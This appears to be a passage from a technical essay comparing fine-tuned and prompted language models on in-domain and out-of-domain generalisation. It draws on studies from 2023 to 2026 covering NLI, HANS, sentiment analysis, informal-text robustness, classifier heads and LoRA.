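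GPT-4 scored well in NLI and dropped only slightly across domains, from 87.0 to 86.0, though it was still behind the fine-tuned model. In sentiment analysis, it beat the fine-tuned model across domains, with 94.7 against 91.7. The contrast was greatest in aspect-based sentiment analysis, which concerns opinions about particular features of a product or service. The fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2 and GPT-4 from 51.0 to 47.9, so the large advantage from fine-tuning within a domain disappeared entirely in the others.

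According to the paper's text, fine-tuned models outperformed every model outside the GPT family, both within and across domains. But in its table, Llama 2 outperformed them across domains in sentiment analysis, 93.9 to 91.7, so prompting's cross-domain advantage wasn't limited to OpenAI's models.

### Comparing models of the same size

Before 2023, researchers often compared RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on a full dataset, with GPT-3, prompted with a few examples. GPT-3 has about 500 times as many weights. If GPT-3 does better on OOD data, the reason could be its size, its pretraining data, the number of task examples or the method. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned and prompted the same pretrained models to isolate the effect of the method. They gave each of seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, 16 examples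 from RTE or MNLI and tested it on the lexical-overlap part of HANS. They repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

The table shows how many points fine-tuning was ahead on average when they chose checkpoints by ID score.

| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
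| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Earlier studies compared small fine-tuned models with large prompted ones, which makes prompting look clearly better. When the models are the same size, fine-tuning does much better than prompting for the two middle-sized models and about as well for the largest. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that the two methods generalise similarly and that both vary a lot between runs. They found much the same with Pythia, another family of models, where fine-tuning was significantly better at most sizes.

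Fine-tuning's lead at the middle sizes is weak evidence of how it compares with strong prompted models. When prompted with examples from RTE, all the models up to 6.7 billion weights had practically the same average on HANS, most likely because they were guessing. The paper also concludes that fine-tuning outperforms prompting at 30 billion weights, but the table shows no such lead. That conclusion seems to rest on checkpoints chosen by their HANS score, which favours fine-tuning because each fine-tuning run offers many checkpoints to choose from. The paraphrase results can't show which method is better either, since only 10 of 70 models fine-tuned on QQP did better than always giving the most common answer.

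OPT's short context also limited prompting, because 32 RTE examples were too long to fit. Fine-tuning can use any number of examples, and the larger models' HANS scores improved with more data. Many later models accept far longer prompts, but they don't necessarily benefit from more examples. Ghosh and colleagues found that two models that accept about 128,000 tokens (word pieces) stopped improving well before that limit.

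### Results from 2025 and 2026

Some later evidence favours prompting over fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, avoided contamination by inventing facts and words. For example, they tested whether a model given the training sentence "femp are more dangerous than glon" could infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. They compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on such sentences with putting the whole training set into its prompt. Prompting did better on these reversals and on simple logical deductions. On reversals about invented celebrities, the prompted model was almost perfect, while the fine-tuned one was almost always wrong.

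Unlike GLUE tasks, these tests require the model to use a fact from the training data, and a fact in the prompt is easier to use than one stored in the weights. In NLI, the test example itself contains the premise and the hypothesis, so the training data only have to teach the model how to label them. Lampinen and colleagues also closed most of the gap by putting the training set in the model's prompt, having it draw inferences, and adding these to the fine-tuning data. In many cases, the fine-tuned model then did better than the prompted one.

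Ghosh and colleagues made a more even comparison in April 2026. They gave fine-tuning and prompting the same examples from an artificial language, using 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They then measured how well each model's probabilities separated valid strings from strings with one random edit that broke the grammar. Fine-tuning did better on the language it had learned, though prompting came close for three of the models. They also created OOD languages by changing one to five of the grammar's rules. The two methods tied on these languages, and both did well only on the one with a single changed rule.

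On MNLI, however, fine-tuning beat prompting both within and across genres. Ghosh and colleagues see this as a contradiction and blame the vague boundary between ID and OOD in natural-language datasets. But a change of genre in MNLI barely lowers accuracy, so the cross-genre test may behave like a second ID test, in which case the two results agree.

The tie on artificial languages is also weak evidence about OOD generalisation in tasks like NLI. One of the changed rules replaces the sequence 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. A model that has learned the original grammar perfectly should reject the new sequence, and its training data gives it no reason to do otherwise. Changing the grammar in this way resembles changing the labelling rule, whereas most OOD tests for NLI aim to change the text and keep the rule.

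*When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026), another study from April 2026, changed only the style of the text. It replaced words with slang or emoji, or added fillers such as "no cap" and "tbh" to the hypothesis. RoBERTa-large was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on SNLI or MNLI, while GPT-4o-mini was given only an instruction and no examples.

| Text | SNLI: RoBERTa-large | SNLI: GPT-4o-mini | MNLI: RoBERTa-large | MNLI: GPT-4o-mini |
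|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 87.9% | 90.6% | 82.6% |
| Slang | 92.8% | 87.3% | 90.1% | 82.6% |
| Emoji | 85.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 82.4% |
| Fillers | 89.8% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.1% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 81.5% |

RoBERTa-large scored higher than GPT-4o-mini every time, and the difference was statistically significant except on SNLI with all three changes. But GPT-4o-mini's scores again dropped less. On SNLI with all three changes, it lost 6 points and RoBERTa-large lost 11. The much smaller ELECTRA-small scored only 75.9% on the same text, so fine-tuning doesn't guarantee a higher score than GPT-4o-mini's.

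RoBERTa-large's advantage may come partly from the annotators' conventions and give-away words it learned in fine-tuning, many of which remain after the changes in style. GPT-4o-mini had no examples to learn them from. The emoji results are also uncertain because several words share one emoji, so a changed sentence can lose information that the original label depended on.

### The classifier head and LoRA

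Fine-tuning can also refer to different methods. BERT-style fine-tuning adds a new classifier head with random weights. Pattern-based fine-tuning turns the task into text, such as a premise followed by "Question:", the hypothesis and "Yes or No?". The model answers with its existing language-model head, which predicts words, so it can start from what it learned about the words "Yes" and "No" during pretraining.

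The choice of head matters because fine-tuning with a random head may damage useful pretrained features. On ten pairs of image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate than training the head alone on in-distribution data, but 7% less accurate on out-of-distribution data. As Boglioni and colleagues point out, their results and those of Mosbach and colleagues don't contradict this finding, because both studies reused the language-model head.

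Using 16 RTE examples, Mosbach and colleagues found that pattern-based fine-tuning, which reuses the model's existing head, did better overall than fine-tuning with a new head. However, they chose the checkpoints by OOD score, so the comparison shows what each method can achieve more than what a researcher without OOD data would get. They also cite earlier work in which the advantage disappeared with many training examples. Reusing the head doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts. In a 2021 study by Utama and colleagues, RoBERTa-large still did badly on HANS after pattern-based fine-tuning, and relied on shortcuts even more when it had more training data. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to RoBERTa-large's small size.

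LoRA changes which weights the training can adjust. In ordinary fine-tuning, every entry of a weight matrix W can change. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns two narrow matrices whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B of size 4,096 × 8 and A of size 8 × 4,096, LoRA trains only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. LoRA and full pattern-based fine-tuning performed very similarly in the experiment with 16 RTE examples, although we might expect training so few weights to preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining and so improve OOD accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues used only full fine-tuning and accept that methods like LoRA could lead to different conclusions.

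A result for "fine-tuning" therefore applies most directly to the same kind of head, trained weights and amount of data.

### How old are the models?

The models in these comparisons of fine-tuning and prompting all date from 2024 or earlier, even in the two studies from 2026, and are far behind the best models of late 2026. OPT, text-davinci-003 and Llama 2 are older still, and the open models that Ghosh and colleagues tested were small even for their time. We can't tell from these studies whether a fine-tuned classifier still beats the best prompted models on ID data, or which method now does better on OOD data.

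Fine-tuned models can quickly lose their lead over prompted ones. In the NLI results from Calderon and colleagues, the best fine-tuned model was 18 points ahead of GPT-3.5 within a genre, but only 4 points ahead of GPT-4. Another 14-point improvement would have put prompting ahead. But a newer model may also respond better to fine-tuning, and its pretraining data are more likely to contain MNLI.
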